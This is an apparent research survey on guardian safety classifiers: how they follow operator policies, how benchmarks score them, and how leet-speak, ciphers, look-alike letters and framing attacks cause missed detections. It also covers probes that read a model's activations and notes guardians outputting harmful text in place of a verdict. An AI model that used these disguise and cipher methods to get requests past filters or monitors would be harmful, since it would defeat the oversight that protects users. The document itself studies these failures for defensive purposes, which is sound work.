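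#### Matching keywords

At level 0, the distractors caused few errors. For most models, over 90% of the errors involved rules on which the conversation gave clear evidence one way or the other. Models often matched words in the rule to words in the conversation without checking the rule's scope, meaning who must say or do what for the rule to apply. For example, GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim that the chatbot had denied or attributed to someone else as the chatbot's own.

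At level 1, most models erred mainly on exceptions. They matched a phrase that resembled an exception's trigger but failed to account for other details that ruled the exception out. As a result, they excused a real violation or reported a breach of an exception that didn't apply. At level 2, conditional rules caused more of the errors. GPT-5.5 handled one such rule correctly at level 1 but failed when the same rule was written in invented terms. It reported the condition itself as broken, although the condition only determined whether another rule was broken.

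Keyword matching is a third explanation, distinct from the two at the start of this section. The model uses the operator's text, so its verdicts change when the text changes, but it responds only to the topic of the rule. It would appear to follow the criteria in a simple test with two very different ones. With a criterion like "The user threatens someone", an operator would notice the problem when the model flags a user who reports having received a threat.

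### Why one model can score 94% and 0%

On Mistral's test gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an F1 of 94.1%, and at level 2 of SafePyramid it had no exact matches at all. Much of the gap comes from how the tests count. Mistral's test takes one yes or no at a time, while SafePyramid requires every rule to be right at once. If a model is right about each rule with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* rules right with probability *pⁿ*. For *p* = 0.94:

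- 16 rules: 0.94¹⁶ ≈ 0.37
- 33 rules: 0.94³³ ≈ 0.13

The first figure is almost exactly what gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored at level 0, and the second is close to GPT-5.5's score at level 2. This is only a rough guide, because errors within one conversation are surely not independent, but it shows that a model can judge individual rules well and still have a low exact-match score.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which the model receives several policies together and must be right about all of them. The larger model did so for 46.3% of the inputs and the smaller for 43.6%. The requirement to be right about every policy can explain these low scores, since a model that was right about each of five policies 86% of the time would score about 47%. On two public datasets, where the answer is a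 single label, the same models had F1 scores between 79% and 83%.

The counting method explains only part of the result. At level 2 the chatbot breaks about 7 of the 33 rules on average, so a model that reported no violations would still judge about 79% of the rules correctly. Zhang and colleagues also measured how far the model's list of broken rules differed from the correct one. For gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, 68.5% of the rules on either list appeared on only one of them. If the model missed about as many rules as it wrongly added, it found roughly half of the broken rules and named a similar number of unbroken ones. That is poor performance on individual rules, and a fairer way of counting would not raise it to 94%.

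The tests differ in the difficulty of their policies. Mistral's questions are short, stand alone and use ordinary words for familiar harms. Level 2 has exceptions, conditions and invented vocabulary. An operator's policy will usually fall between these, and most real policies contain no fictional concepts. Zhang and colleagues present the invented frameworks as a diagnostic tool. The Level 1 result is therefore more worrying, because ordinary company policies are full of exceptions.

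Granite Guardian was not among the models tested in SafePyramid, so these scores don't measure how well it would cope with an operator's own definition. Zhang and colleagues count it as a model with fixed categories, although its input has a place for such a definition.

### When a low score means that the model obeyed

Conversely, a test can penalise a model for following its criterion. This may have happened to ShieldGemma in the 2024 comparison from the first section, where Padhi and colleagues gave it only the "dangerous content" policy but scored it on every kind of harm. A model that ignored its policy and flagged everything harmful would have done better than the ShieldGemma models, which had detection rates of 0.26 to 0.30 and precision of 0.85 to 0.89.

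How much the policy's scope explains the low detection rate depends on the share of harmful test messages that concerned dangerous content. If that share had been 30%, a model that followed the policy perfectly would have detected 30% of all the harmful messages, and ShieldGemma's result would be close to perfect. If it had been 60%, ShieldGemma would have missed at least half of the messages that its policy covered.

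A threshold that is too high produces the same pattern, since the system then flags only obvious cases and is usually right about them. A tester could distinguish the two explanations by checking the scores of the missed messages. Insults with scores near 0 would suggest that the policy's scope is the cause, while dangerous requests that score just below the threshold would suggest that the threshold is. The tester could also run each message under every ShieldGemma policy and flag it if any score reaches the same threshold. If the detection rate then rises steeply, scope was the main cause.

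Scope probably accounts for much of the gap in the 2024 figures, but some results elsewhere need another explanation. Suleymanov and colleagues ran three sizes of ShieldGemma on chatbot replies to nine kinds of jailbreak. The 2-billion-parameter model detected 16% of the harmful replies, the 9-billion model 4%, and the 27-billion model 42%. If all three used the same policy, its scope cannot explain these differences, which must come from the models' ability or from where their scores lie relative to the threshold.

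In the same paper, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b classified 92% of those jailbreak replies correctly, which Suleymanov and colleagues attribute to a prompt that followed the same safety standard as the human labellers. Its accuracy averaged 82% on eight other test sets, which have their own definitions of harm. Those sets also differ in difficulty, so the ten-point gap is not a clean measure of how much using the labellers' standard helps.

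### How developers train models to follow new criteria

If each training example always has the same label, a model can learn that label and ignore the policy supplied with the example. In an extreme case, Piao and colleagues trained a model only on their most permissive policy, under which every image is safe. The model then called every image safe under all five policies. Developers avoid this by giving the same content different labels under different policies, so the model has to use the policy to predict the label.

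#### Near-miss categories

*Shieldstral* describes how Mistral's developers used neighbouring categories for this purpose. A language model receives a harmless text, a target category and a neighbouring category. It rewrites the text to fit the target but not the neighbour, and writes a question about each category. The rewritten text then appears in training twice, once with the target question, labelled "yes", and once with the neighbour question, labelled "no". Since both questions describe harms, the guardian model can't get the labels right by detecting harm alone. The developers made about 4.4 million examples this way, in addition to 45 million from public text datasets. In the public data, they also paired harmful texts with questions about harms that were absent.

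On the validation set, training on public data alone gave an F1 of 61.1%, and adding the generated examples raised it to 84.4%. However, that version's published accuracy, precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about half of the near misses. The developers then merged it with two other versions of the model by blending their parameters without further training. F1 rose only to 88.7%, but the implied false alarm rate on near misses dropped to about one in eight. The merge also restored some of the accuracy on ordinary safety data that the model had lost when the generated examples were added.

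#### Altered policies

Another method keeps the text the same and edits the policy. *SingGuard* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, describes a guardian model for text and images. To train it, the team broadened, narrowed or reprioritised policies, or added exemptions to them, and worked out the label again after each edit. Suppose a rule forbids naming doses of medicines. Adding an exemption for doses printed on the packet would change the label for "The packet says one tablet a day" from unsafe to safe. The team also included edits that leave the label unchanged, so the model couldn't simply learn that an edited policy means a different label.

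SingGuard's training data also varied the order, titles and length of the rules, and included rules that language models had invented outside the usual categories, for example about behaviour in sport. On a test with changing rules, SingGuard with written reasoning was more accurate than Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model without this training (74.2% against 64.7%), but still got about a quarter of its verdicts wrong.

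SingGuard can give a provisional verdict, then reason through the rules and give a final one. The team found that the reasoning tended to justify the provisional verdict instead of checking it. They therefore excluded the first token from the update in the last stage of training, which rewarded correct final answers, so that the reward acted on the reasoning and the final answer.

#### Comparing opposite policies directly

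Song and colleagues built the paired test into the training itself. They showed PolicyShiftGuard the same image under a policy that blocks it and a policy that permits it. Besides penalising wrong verdicts, they added a penalty for scores that were too close together:

penalty = max(0, *m* − (*s*_block − *s*_permit))

Here *s*_block is the model's score for "unsafe" under the blocking policy, *s*_permit is its score under the permitting policy, and *m* is the minimum gap the developers want between them. If *m* is 1, scores of 2.0 and 1.6 give a penalty of 0.6, and scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give no penalty. A model that gives an image the same score under both policies receives the full penalty of *m*.

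With this comparison, the 7-billion-parameter model's average F1 was 76.9, but without it the score was 59.2. The same model had scored 72.9 before training on any of these pairs, so the extra examples lowered its score unless the training compared them. Song and colleagues also trained versions that reasoned in writing, and these did worse, at 64.6. SingGuard's developers instead kept written reasoning for hard cases. The two teams used different tests and training methods, so it remains unclear when reasoning is worth training for.

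#### What carries over to other rules

Training models to reason from policies helps on rules that resemble the training rules. OpenAI reports that this training raised its larger open model's accuracy on several policies at once from 32.5% to 46.3%, and its smaller model's from 32.1% to 43.6%.

DynaGuard shows how limited the benefit can be. Its developers built it to apply rules written by users, yet it had only 6.5% exact matches at SafePyramid's easiest level, even with one rule at a time. Zhang and colleagues note that the benchmark published with DynaGuard has many rules about the form of a reply, such as a ban on emojis. A model can check for emojis with little understanding of who said what to whom, but most of SafePyramid's rules require that understanding. A developer's statement that a model accepts custom policies is therefore weak evidence that it will apply a particular operator's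 rule correctly, unless the model did well on rules of that type.

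## What does disguised writing do to the text a guardian model reads?

The tests in the previous section used ordinary spelling. Disguise adds an earlier point of failure, because a guardian model has to work out what a message means before it can apply a criterion. Leet-speak makes this harder by changing the tokens the model receives.

### How leet-speak breaks up words

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, works from a fixed vocabulary. Developers often build this vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from the smallest units of text and repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair in a large collection of writing. Common words end up as single tokens, while the tokenizer splits rare strings into shorter pieces.

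A tokenizer might cut the baker's sentence from the first section like this:

- Plain: Fresh | bread | is | ready | at | seven
- Leet-speak: Fr | 35 | h | br | 34 | d | 15 | r | 34 | dy | 47 | 53 | v | 3 | n

Both versions have 29 characters, but the plain one has 6 tokens and the leet-speak one 15. The exact cuts vary, and some tokenizers make every digit a separate token. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, give a measured example with a simple cipher that shifts each letter three places along the alphabet. GPT-4o's tokenizer cut a passage of 613 characters into 128 tokens before the shift and 294 after it. (They use this difference to build a filter, which detects disguise rather than harm.)

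In a model's training data, "bread" appears in many sentences about food, and "34" appears in prices, ages and addresses. To read "br34d", the model has to combine "br", "34" and "d" into a word that none of them suggests alone, using the surrounding text and any leet-speak it was trained on.

### Other kinds of disguise

Leet-speak is one way of disguising text with look-alike characters. Another is to use letters from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а", which looks like a Latin "a" but which computers treat as a different character. Altered spacing puts gaps inside words, as in "Fre sh bre ad", or removes the gaps between them. Encodings and ciphers replace or rearrange all the letters according to a rule. Invisible characters take up no room on the screen, but the tokenizer still receives them.

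### Three possible outcomes

When a guardian model receives a disguised message, one of three things can happen:

1. It reads the message and judges it as it would judge the plain version.
2. It reads the message but no longer connects it with harm, perhaps because nearly all the harmful examples in its training had ordinary spelling.
3. It cannot read the message.

The verdict alone doesn't show which of these happened. A guardian model that must answer yes or no can't report that it failed to read the text, so it gives one of those answers anyway, which might be right by luck.

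Asking the model which words led to its verdict is not a reliable check. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 18 guardian models for a verdict and the words supporting it. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the best at picking out the words, had an F1 of 88% for its verdicts on user prompts but only 12% for the words. The F1 for the words measured their overlap with passages that mostly came from three large language models.

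An operator can instead test whether a model can read disguised text by using criteria unrelated to harm. For the baker's leet-speak, the right verdict is yes under "The message mentions bread" and no under "The message mentions fish". If a model gets many such pairs right but misses harmful leet-speak requests that it flags in plain spelling, it can evidently read leet-speak but probably fails to connect the request with harm when the request is disguised.

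A request that the guardian can't read is dangerous only if the chatbot can read it. If neither can, the chatbot will probably answer some other question or ask what the user means, and the user gets no help with anything harmful. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest that some chatbots understand text their guardians don't because the developers of the two systems used different training data.

There are two complications. A forum's readers are human, and many people read leet-speak easily. Also, an AI agent that can run code may be able to decode a text with a program even if the underlying model couldn't read it unaided.

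### When chat models fail to understand

In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) measured how often disguise stops a model from understanding a request. Maddula wrote 300 harmful requests in seven surface forms each, making 2,100 prompts. Five chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters answered each prompt once, giving 10,500 responses. The study did not test guardian models.

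Most safety tests record only whether the model complied or refused. Maddula used four labels: harmful compliance, safe response, comprehension failure (such as answering a different question) and indeterminate. A larger language model assigned most of the labels. The table shows each label's share of the 1,500 responses per surface form, except indeterminate, which never exceeded 1.3%.

| Surface form | Harmful compliance | Safe response | Comprehension failure |
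|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22.9 | 76.9 | 0.3 |
| Emojis added | 20.3 | 79.6 | 0.1 |
| Invisible characters | 17.2 | 82.1 | 0.7 |
| Look-alike Cyrillic letters | 16.9 | 76.3 | 6.3 |
| Leet-speak with emojis | 2.4 | 60.4 | 36.5 |
| Leet-speak, emojis and Cyrillic letters | 2.4 | 62.4 | 34.5 |
| Encoded | 0.1 | 32.9 | 65.6 |

Leet-speak led to far fewer harmful answers, mostly because the models didn't understand the questions. Safe responses also became less common, while comprehension failures increased. Maddula traced the 343 plain requests that had produced harmful answers. In leet-speak, 242 of them led to comprehension failures, 67 to safe responses and 26 to harmful answers again, while 8 had indeterminate results.

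Mistral 7B misread "573p-by-573p", leet-speak for "step-by-step", as an image size of 573 by 573 pixels. It also answered encoded requests with a tomato sauce recipe and the opening lines of *Hamlet*. Maddula reports that models often said they had decoded the text successfully, then answered an unrelated harmless request.

The figures also show roughly how often a model reads a disguised request but no longer treats it as harmful. Of the 1,157 requests that did not produce a harmful answer in plain text, 10 did in leet-speak and 46 (about 4%) did with Cyrillic look-alikes. Some of these changes may be chance, since Maddula sampled each prompt only once. Still, look-alike letters left most requests readable, so a model could understand a request and misjudge it.

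The pooled figures depend heavily on Mistral 7B, which gave 273 of the 343 harmful answers to plain requests and failed to understand 84% of the leet-speak requests. Llama 3.1 8B failed on 37% and Gemma 2 9B on only 3%, although the three models are similar in size. A model that could read one disguise also couldn't always read another. Gemma 3 4B failed on 16% of the leet-speak prompts but 96% of the encoded ones, while Llama 3.1 8B failed on 27% of the encoded prompts.

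Several features of the study limit what it can establish about leet-speak. Maddula added two emojis to each leet-speak prompt and ran compressed versions of the models, which may read worse than the originals. The study included no harmless prompts for comparison, so the models might have found harmless leet-speak just as hard to read. The labels may also overstate comprehension failure, since a human annotator checked 29 comprehension-failure labels on leet-speak, mixed and encoded prompts and agreed with 19. But even if a third of the comprehension failures on leet-speak were wrongly labelled, about 24% of the responses to leet-speak prompts would still be failures.

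Guardian models could do better or worse than these chat models. Judging a request takes less understanding than answering it, and a guardian might flag a message it only partly understands because it recognises a few words. But misunderstanding is harder to detect in a guardian than in a chat model that answers with a recipe, because the guardian's "no" looks the same whether or not it understood the message.

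### A small guardian in front of a large model

Several of the guardian models in the first section have 3 billion parameters or fewer. The chatbot they protect is often far larger and was trained on more unusual writing. An operator who upgrades the chatbot but keeps the same guardian may therefore widen the gap in reading ability.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering a model's prompts and its responses faces significant computational barriers. The paper concludes that developers can't achieve alignment by leaving the judging to filters outside the model. This result concerns what filters can guarantee in principle, so it doesn't predict how often a given guardian will miss leet-speak.

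In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) tested guardian models of different sizes on the same harmful Russian requests, first in plain writing and then in eight altered versions. The table gives the percentage of requests each model missed.

| Guardian model | Parameters | Missed, plain | Missed, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 14 | 21 |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 9 | 18 |
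| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 8 | 15 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 billion | 12 | 31 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 10 | 21 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 32 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 43 | 38 |

Larger Qwen3Guard models missed fewer altered requests, but they also missed fewer plain ones. The alterations raised the miss rate by 7, 9 and 7 percentage points at the three sizes, so the larger models seem better at judging requests in general rather than at handling disguise. Size did help YuFeng-XGuard with the alterations, which raised the miss rate by 19 points for the small model and 11 for the large one. The larger Llama Guard 3 model missed more requests than the smaller one. Both missed fewer requests after the alterations but also flagged more harmless ones, so they may have been reacting to the odd writing itself.

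These averages probably understate the effect of heavy disguise, because the eight alterations include mild ones such as writing everything in capitals.

Training can also change the result without a change in model size. Oblakov and colleagues' own guardian model has 0.6 billion parameters. An early version missed 67.5% of harmful requests written as if typed with the wrong keyboard layout selected. The developers then found that their training examples used different substitutes for a few letters. After they corrected this and rebalanced the training data, the model missed 12.5%. The two versions differ in other ways too, so the correction may not account for the whole improvement. The released model also flags 26% of harmless requests in this form, which suggests that it sometimes reacts to the disguise instead of the request's content.

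Operators therefore can't reliably tell from a guardian model's size whether it can read a particular disguise. Rewording a harm criterion won't help if the model can't work out what the message asks for. Screening the chatbot's reply as well can help, because if the chatbot understands a leet-speak request and answers in ordinary spelling, the guardian can judge the answer without decoding the request.

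### Reading the main model's activations

A probe avoids the gap in reading ability by using the main model's own understanding. It is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds them up and turns the total into a score. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) has about 262,000 parameters, compared with the model's 8 billion.

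He and colleagues trained such probes on ordinary text, then tested whether they could recognise harmful requests written in five ciphers. Some of the ciphers replaced letters with numbers or other letters, and others rearranged the letters.

At first, Llama could not read the ciphers, and the probes' AUC was about 60%, little better than guessing. The team then trained an add-on that taught Llama to read the ciphers, without changing the probes. The best probe design's AUC rose to as much as 98.85%, close to its 99.90% on plain text.

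The probe worked without retraining, so Llama's activations for a message it had decoded must have resembled those for plain text, at least in the respects that the probe measures. In this experiment, once the model could read a message, its activations regained most of their connection with harm. But the share of pairs in which a harmless message outscored a harmful one rose from 0.10% to 1.15%, more than elevenfold. This increase could matter to an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms.

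The training also mimics a real threat. Some companies let customers train a model further, and a malicious customer could teach it a private cipher that no outside guardian can read. A probe would still work because it reads the activations of the model that learned the cipher. He and colleagues didn't test attackers who try to fool the probe.

Probes can't simply replace guardian models that use custom criteria. A probe learns what to detect from labelled examples, so an operator can't change its criteria by editing a sentence. Probes also need the main model's activations, which an operator who rents that model over the internet usually can't access.

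### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

A guardian model that reasons in writing could first write out "Fresh bread is ready at seven" and then judge this plain version, which consists of familiar tokens. A model that answers immediately has to decode the text internally before its first token. Reasoning therefore plausibly helps with disguised text, but there is little direct evidence.

In a separate part of Maddula's study, the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b failed to understand only 4% of the leet-speak prompts and gave safe responses to 94%. Its guardian version, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, can probably read leet-speak too. But Gemma 2 9B, which is not a reasoning model, failed to understand only 3%, so reasoning may not explain the result. Maddula excluded gpt-oss-20b from the main comparison because part of its run used different settings. These settings left all 300 of its answers to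 encoded prompts empty, so its ability to read them is unknown.

A guardian model's reasoning can also go wrong when it decodes the request. Mistral 7B turned one encoded request into a tomato sauce recipe. A guardian model that made the same mistake would judge the recipe and find it safe.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) found that, on ordinary text, reasoning improved the overall accuracy of safety classifiers but made them detect less harmful text when few false alarms were allowed. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a version of Llama 3 8B trained for the task detected 40.0% of harmful texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

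This happened because reasoning pushed the risk scores towards 0 or 1, as IBM's thinking mode probably does. In one case, a general Llama model gave a harmless message a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% by the end. When harmless messages score that high, raising the threshold can't clear them without also losing many correct detections. Chegini and colleagues got most of the benefits of both modes by combining their scores.

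To find out whether reasoning helps a guardian model detect disguised requests, researchers would have to run the same model on the same disguised messages with reasoning on and off, and compare detection rates at equal false alarm rates. Neither Maddula nor Chegini and colleagues did this. An operator whose model has both modes can run the comparison on a small scale. If the reasoning includes a plain version of the message, the operator can also compare that version with the original to see whether the model decoded it correctly.

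## Can a custom criterion make a guardian model catch disguised requests?

An operator worried about leet-speak can mention it in the criterion. This might help when the guardian model can read a message but doesn't connect it with harm, though it is unlikely to help when the model can't read the message at all. No known published experiment tries different criteria on the same disguised messages. The available tests change either the writing or the criterion, so any conclusion about the two together is an inference.

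### Harm, disguise or both

A harm criterion is about what the message asks for, and a disguise criterion is about its surface form. A combined criterion requires both. An operator worried about fraud might write:

- Harm criterion: "The message asks for help with fraud."
- Disguise criterion: "The message uses digits or symbols in place of letters, or hides its words in some other way."
- Combined criterion: "The message asks for help with fraud and also uses digits, symbols or a code to hide its words."

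These are the correct verdicts on four messages:

| Message | Harm | Disguise | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmless: "Fresh bread is ready at seven" | no | no | no |
| Disguised, harmless: "Fr35h br34d 15 r34dy 47 53v3n" | no | yes | no |
| Plain, harmful: a request for help with fraud | yes | no | no |
| Disguised, harmful: the same request in leet-speak | yes | yes | yes |

The model's verdicts on the two middle rows can show which criterion it is applying, but a test that contains only disguised harmful messages can't, because the correct verdict on the last message is yes under all three criteria.

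A model that applies the disguise criterion perfectly flags every harmless message in leet-speak, including the baker's. Raising the threshold won't help, because the baker's message meets the criterion as fully as the request for fraud does. An operator who only wants to know whether a message is in leet-speak doesn't need a guardian model. Zychlinski and Kainan's filter, which only computes the average number of characters per token, separated leet-speak from regular text with an F1 between 0.994 and 0.998, depending on the tokenizer.

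The combined criterion does not flag the baker, but it misses every harmful request written in ordinary spelling. If 95 of 100 harmful messages use ordinary spelling, even a perfect combined criterion detects only the other 5. The operator therefore has to run it alongside a harm criterion and flag a message if either verdict is yes.

With a perfect model, though, this pair of criteria would flag the same messages as the harm criterion alone. The combined criterion is useful only if the model misses a disguised request under the harm criterion but flags it under the combined one.

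For the same reason, operators gain nothing by getting separate verdicts on harm and disguise and flagging only the messages that meet both criteria. If the model misses a disguised request under the harm criterion, the request goes unflagged whatever the second verdict is. Mentioning disguise can help only if it is in the same criterion as harm, where it can influence how the model judges harm.

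A simpler wording to try is "The message asks for help with fraud, even if digits or symbols replace some of its letters." This is still a harm criterion, since its correct verdicts are the same as those in the first column of the table. It mentions the disguise without requiring it, so it also covers plain requests and needs no second check.

### Granite Guardian's jailbreaking criterion

IBM's Granite Guardian models have a built-in jailbreaking criterion that might seem to cover disguised requests already. Padhi and colleagues define jailbreaking as deliberate circumvention of an AI system's safeguards or ethical guidelines, using prompts or scenarios "designed to manipulate the AI into generating restricted or inappropriate content".

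Under this definition, the correct verdict on the baker's leet-speak is no, because the baker isn't asking for anything restricted. The correct verdict on a plain request for help with fraud is also no, because asking openly doesn't circumvent anything. If writing the request in leet-speak counts as circumvention, the correct verdicts are the same as for the combined criterion. An operator would then also have to run a harm criterion alongside the jailbreaking criterion.

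Some jailbreak classifications include disguised spelling. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) has a class for encoding and obfuscation, which covers dropping vowels and substituting look-alike characters, and notes that other classifications have similar classes under different names.

IBM's examples and training data, however, point mainly to manipulative framing. The annotators' guidelines illustrate jailbreaking with a user who needs help hacking into a computer to save humanity. Another example in the paper is a question, asked "out of curiosity", about how people choose their passwords, and both examples use ordinary spelling.

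To create training data, Padhi and colleagues had language models rewrite harmful requests using 24 strategies. The published strategies change how a request is presented or structured, for instance by giving it a historical setting. The instructions also required the rewrites to be coherent and fluent, which would discourage leet-speak. The team added examples of social engineering and prompts from automated methods that search for weaknesses in chat models. Some of those methods can produce strange-looking text, so Granite Guardian's training data probably includes unusual strings. It is unclear whether the data includes many harmful requests in leet-speak.

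When labelling user prompts, annotators also agreed less about jailbreaking than about any other risk. Three people independently labelled each example, and their agreement was 0.725 for jailbreaking, compared with 0.863 for violence and 0.894 for unethical behaviour (Padhi and colleagues don't name the statistic). This may be partly because the categories overlap, since the request to hack a computer to save humanity is also a request for unethical help. The model learned the jailbreaking criterion from less consistent human labels, which makes its verdicts on unusual cases harder to predict.

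In the paper's only result for the jailbreaking criterion, Granite Guardian had a recall of 1.0 on the jailbreak prompts in ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a public chatbot from spring 2023. But a model that answered yes to everything would also have a recall of 1.0, and Padhi and colleagues give no false alarm rate for this criterion. They also don't report how many of the prompts, if any, had disguised spelling.

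An operator should therefore not assume that the jailbreaking criterion covers leet-speak. It may well flag a leet-speak request that also contains a manipulative story, but the story could be what triggered the verdict.

### Detection rates on disguised text

Few evaluations of guardian models report separate detection rates for plain and disguised versions of the same requests. The Russian test by Oblakov and colleagues, described in the previous section, does. Altering the requests made Qwen3Guard miss more of them and Llama Guard 3 miss fewer.

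Ciphers are harder to catch. *TrajGuard* (2026), a paper on a defence that monitors a chat model's internal states, compares that defence with Llama Guard 3 on four chat models and twelve attack methods. Against Llama Guard 3, attacks succeeded 20% to 26% of the time on average, depending on the chat model. Two methods succeeded 56% to 70% of the time, and none of the others exceeded 41%. The two are presumably ciphers and DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction, because the paper names these as the attacks on which Llama Guard 3 fails badly.

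DeepInception doesn't change the spelling, so strange tokens can't explain both failures. The figures also don't translate directly into detection rates, because an attack succeeds only if the guardian misses it and the chatbot then gives a harmful answer. When the chatbot can't understand a cipher, the attack fails even if the guardian missed it, so the guardian's miss rate may be higher than these figures.

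#### Scores on mixed attacks

Developers more often report a single score for a mixture of attacks. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the report on Alibaba's guardian model of the same name, compares many models on three sets of attack prompts. The table shows F1 scores for user prompts.

| Guardian model | StrongReject | BreakShell | S-Eval attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 98.5 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
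| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 95.3 | 61.4 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose | 99.0 | 68.2 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | 99.8 | 95.2 | 85.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 99.2 | 91.4 | 86.7 |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.3 |

None of these scores separates spelling disguises from manipulative stories, so a model could have a high F1 and still miss most leet-speak. F1 can also make a weak result look better than it is. If a test set contains only harmful prompts, precision is always 1, and an F1 of 71.6 corresponds to a detection rate of only 56%.

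The two Qwen3Guard rows are the most useful part of the table for an operator thinking about criteria. They come from one model and differ only in whether the texts it labels "controversial" count as unsafe (strict) or safe (loose). Switching to strict raised F1 on BreakShell from 68.2 to 95.2. The model had therefore labeled many of these attacks controversial, and the operator's choice of setting determined whether it caught them. The model may have been responding to the harm or only to the odd presentation. The strict setting also lowered F1 on ToxicChat's ordinary user messages from 81.3 to 63.7.

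High scores on public attack prompts may not carry over to new ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardian models on 1,445 prompts, of which 145 were new. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into training data. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many presented harmful requests as business or research tasks. Because the new prompts relied mostly on framing, the 57-point gap doesn't measure the effect of leet-speak.

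Young also found that Granite Guardian 3.2 and an Nvidia guardian model sometimes produced harmful content instead of a verdict. Software should therefore treat anything other than a valid verdict as a fault and hide the guardian's raw output from users.

#### Changes of format

Changing the format of an action can alter a guardian's verdict even when the change isn't meant to disguise anything. *ToolRosetta* (2026) rewrites AI agents' actions in different formats, such as shell commands (text commands to a computer), and compares the verdicts with those after a control change. For TS-Guard, a guardian model for agents, the share of verdicts that changed was 15.6 percentage points higher under the shell format than under the control.

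TS-Guard's detection rate rose by 6.6 points, but its balanced accuracy fell from 0.903 to 0.829, which implies that its false alarm rate rose by about 21 points. An operator who looked only at the detection rate would conclude that the new format had improved the model. Llama Guard 3 showed the same pattern in the Russian test.

Other models reacted differently. On another set of agent tasks, the shell format lowered an Nvidia guardian model's false alarm rate by 5.8 points without changing its detection rate. StepGuard, a newer model from the group behind TS-Guard, stayed within 1.1 points of the control. Its developers had trained it on examples that share a context but contain different actions, which may have taught it to focus on the action itself. These tests all used the same task, spotting unsafe actions, so they don't show whether a differently worded criterion would have made TS-Guard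 less sensitive to the format.

### What the makers did not test

Padhi and colleagues evaluated Granite Guardian under the general harm definition and under groundedness, which asks whether an answer agrees with its source documents. They chose these two because the standards for testing other risks are still developing. Apart from the ToxicChat result, their paper includes no test of the jailbreaking criterion. It also includes no test of custom criteria, which they say "require testing". According to IBM's documentation, the developers trained and tested the model only on English data. Leet-speak based on English words may count as English, but neither source reports a test of it.

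In the technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI tested the guardian models as chatbots. It inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests and measured how often the models avoided unsafe replies. Depending on the type of harm, the smaller model did so 91.6% to 96.3% of the time and the larger one 98.2% to 99.3%.

These figures are for a use that OpenAI advises against. A model's refusal to answer a disguised request doesn't show that it would label the request correctly under an operator's policy, since it might have refused because it couldn't interpret the text. OpenAI's classification tests do use policies, but they have no separate scores for disguised messages.

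Another of the chat tests matters for guardian models because they constantly read text from strangers. The user tries to make the model say "access granted" when the system message forbids it. The larger guardian model resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%, both less often than the general models OpenAI made them from. Someone could similarly write a message that tells a guardian model what verdict to give. The test doesn't show how often that would work, since saying a forbidden phrase is different from giving a verdict, but an operator should include such messages when testing.

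Independent testers haven't filled these gaps. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (February 2025), a benchmark of defences against prompt attacks, notes that there are few frameworks for comparing guardrails and that published evaluations use different datasets and metrics. Some later work still tests disguise and custom policies separately.

The YuFeng-XGuard report tests attacks and custom policies separately. Its attack tests give gpt-oss-safeguard-20b a single set of harm standards, taken from the annotation of YuFeng-XGuard's training data. Its custom policy tests change the rules but don't report results for disguised text. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b has an F1 of 91.4 on BreakShell and 77 on new e-commerce rules, but how it would apply a new rule to leet-speak can't be predicted from either figure.

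*AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a new guardian model from the bank Capital One. The model judges messages against policies that the operator supplies with each request. The team set aside 20 categories of input before training and wrote test policies for them. AdaGuard's F1 on this test was between 86.6 and 88.2, depending on how much it reasoned.

That is a good score, but WildGuard, an older model with fixed safety categories, reached 77.5 on the same test. A model can therefore do fairly well on it without being built to follow policies. The main comparison also has no separate score for disguised messages.

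### Does naming the disguise help?

The wording of a policy can make a large difference to what a model catches. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tests a filter that stops AI coding tools from leaking confidential data. On the same 927 prompts, the same model caught 60.1% of the leaks when given a one-line instruction and 96.5% when given a full written policy. The false alarm rate rose only from 1.6% to 3.0%. With an irrelevant text of similar length, the model caught 59.2% and raised more false alarms, so the improvement didn't come from extra length.

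The full policy presumably helped by explaining what counted as a leak. By analogy, a criterion could plausibly help a guardian model by stating that a request still counts when digits replace letters. The model might otherwise treat leet-speak as a joke, a typing error or a harmless string of characters. Maddula's results for chat models with Cyrillic look-alike letters suggest that such cases exist but are uncommon.

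However, the PolicyGuard test covered rules about data leaks, not disguised text. A longer policy can supply a missing definition, but it doesn't change the message's tokens. If the model can't read "br34d" as "bread", an instruction to look for disguised words doesn't tell it what the word is.

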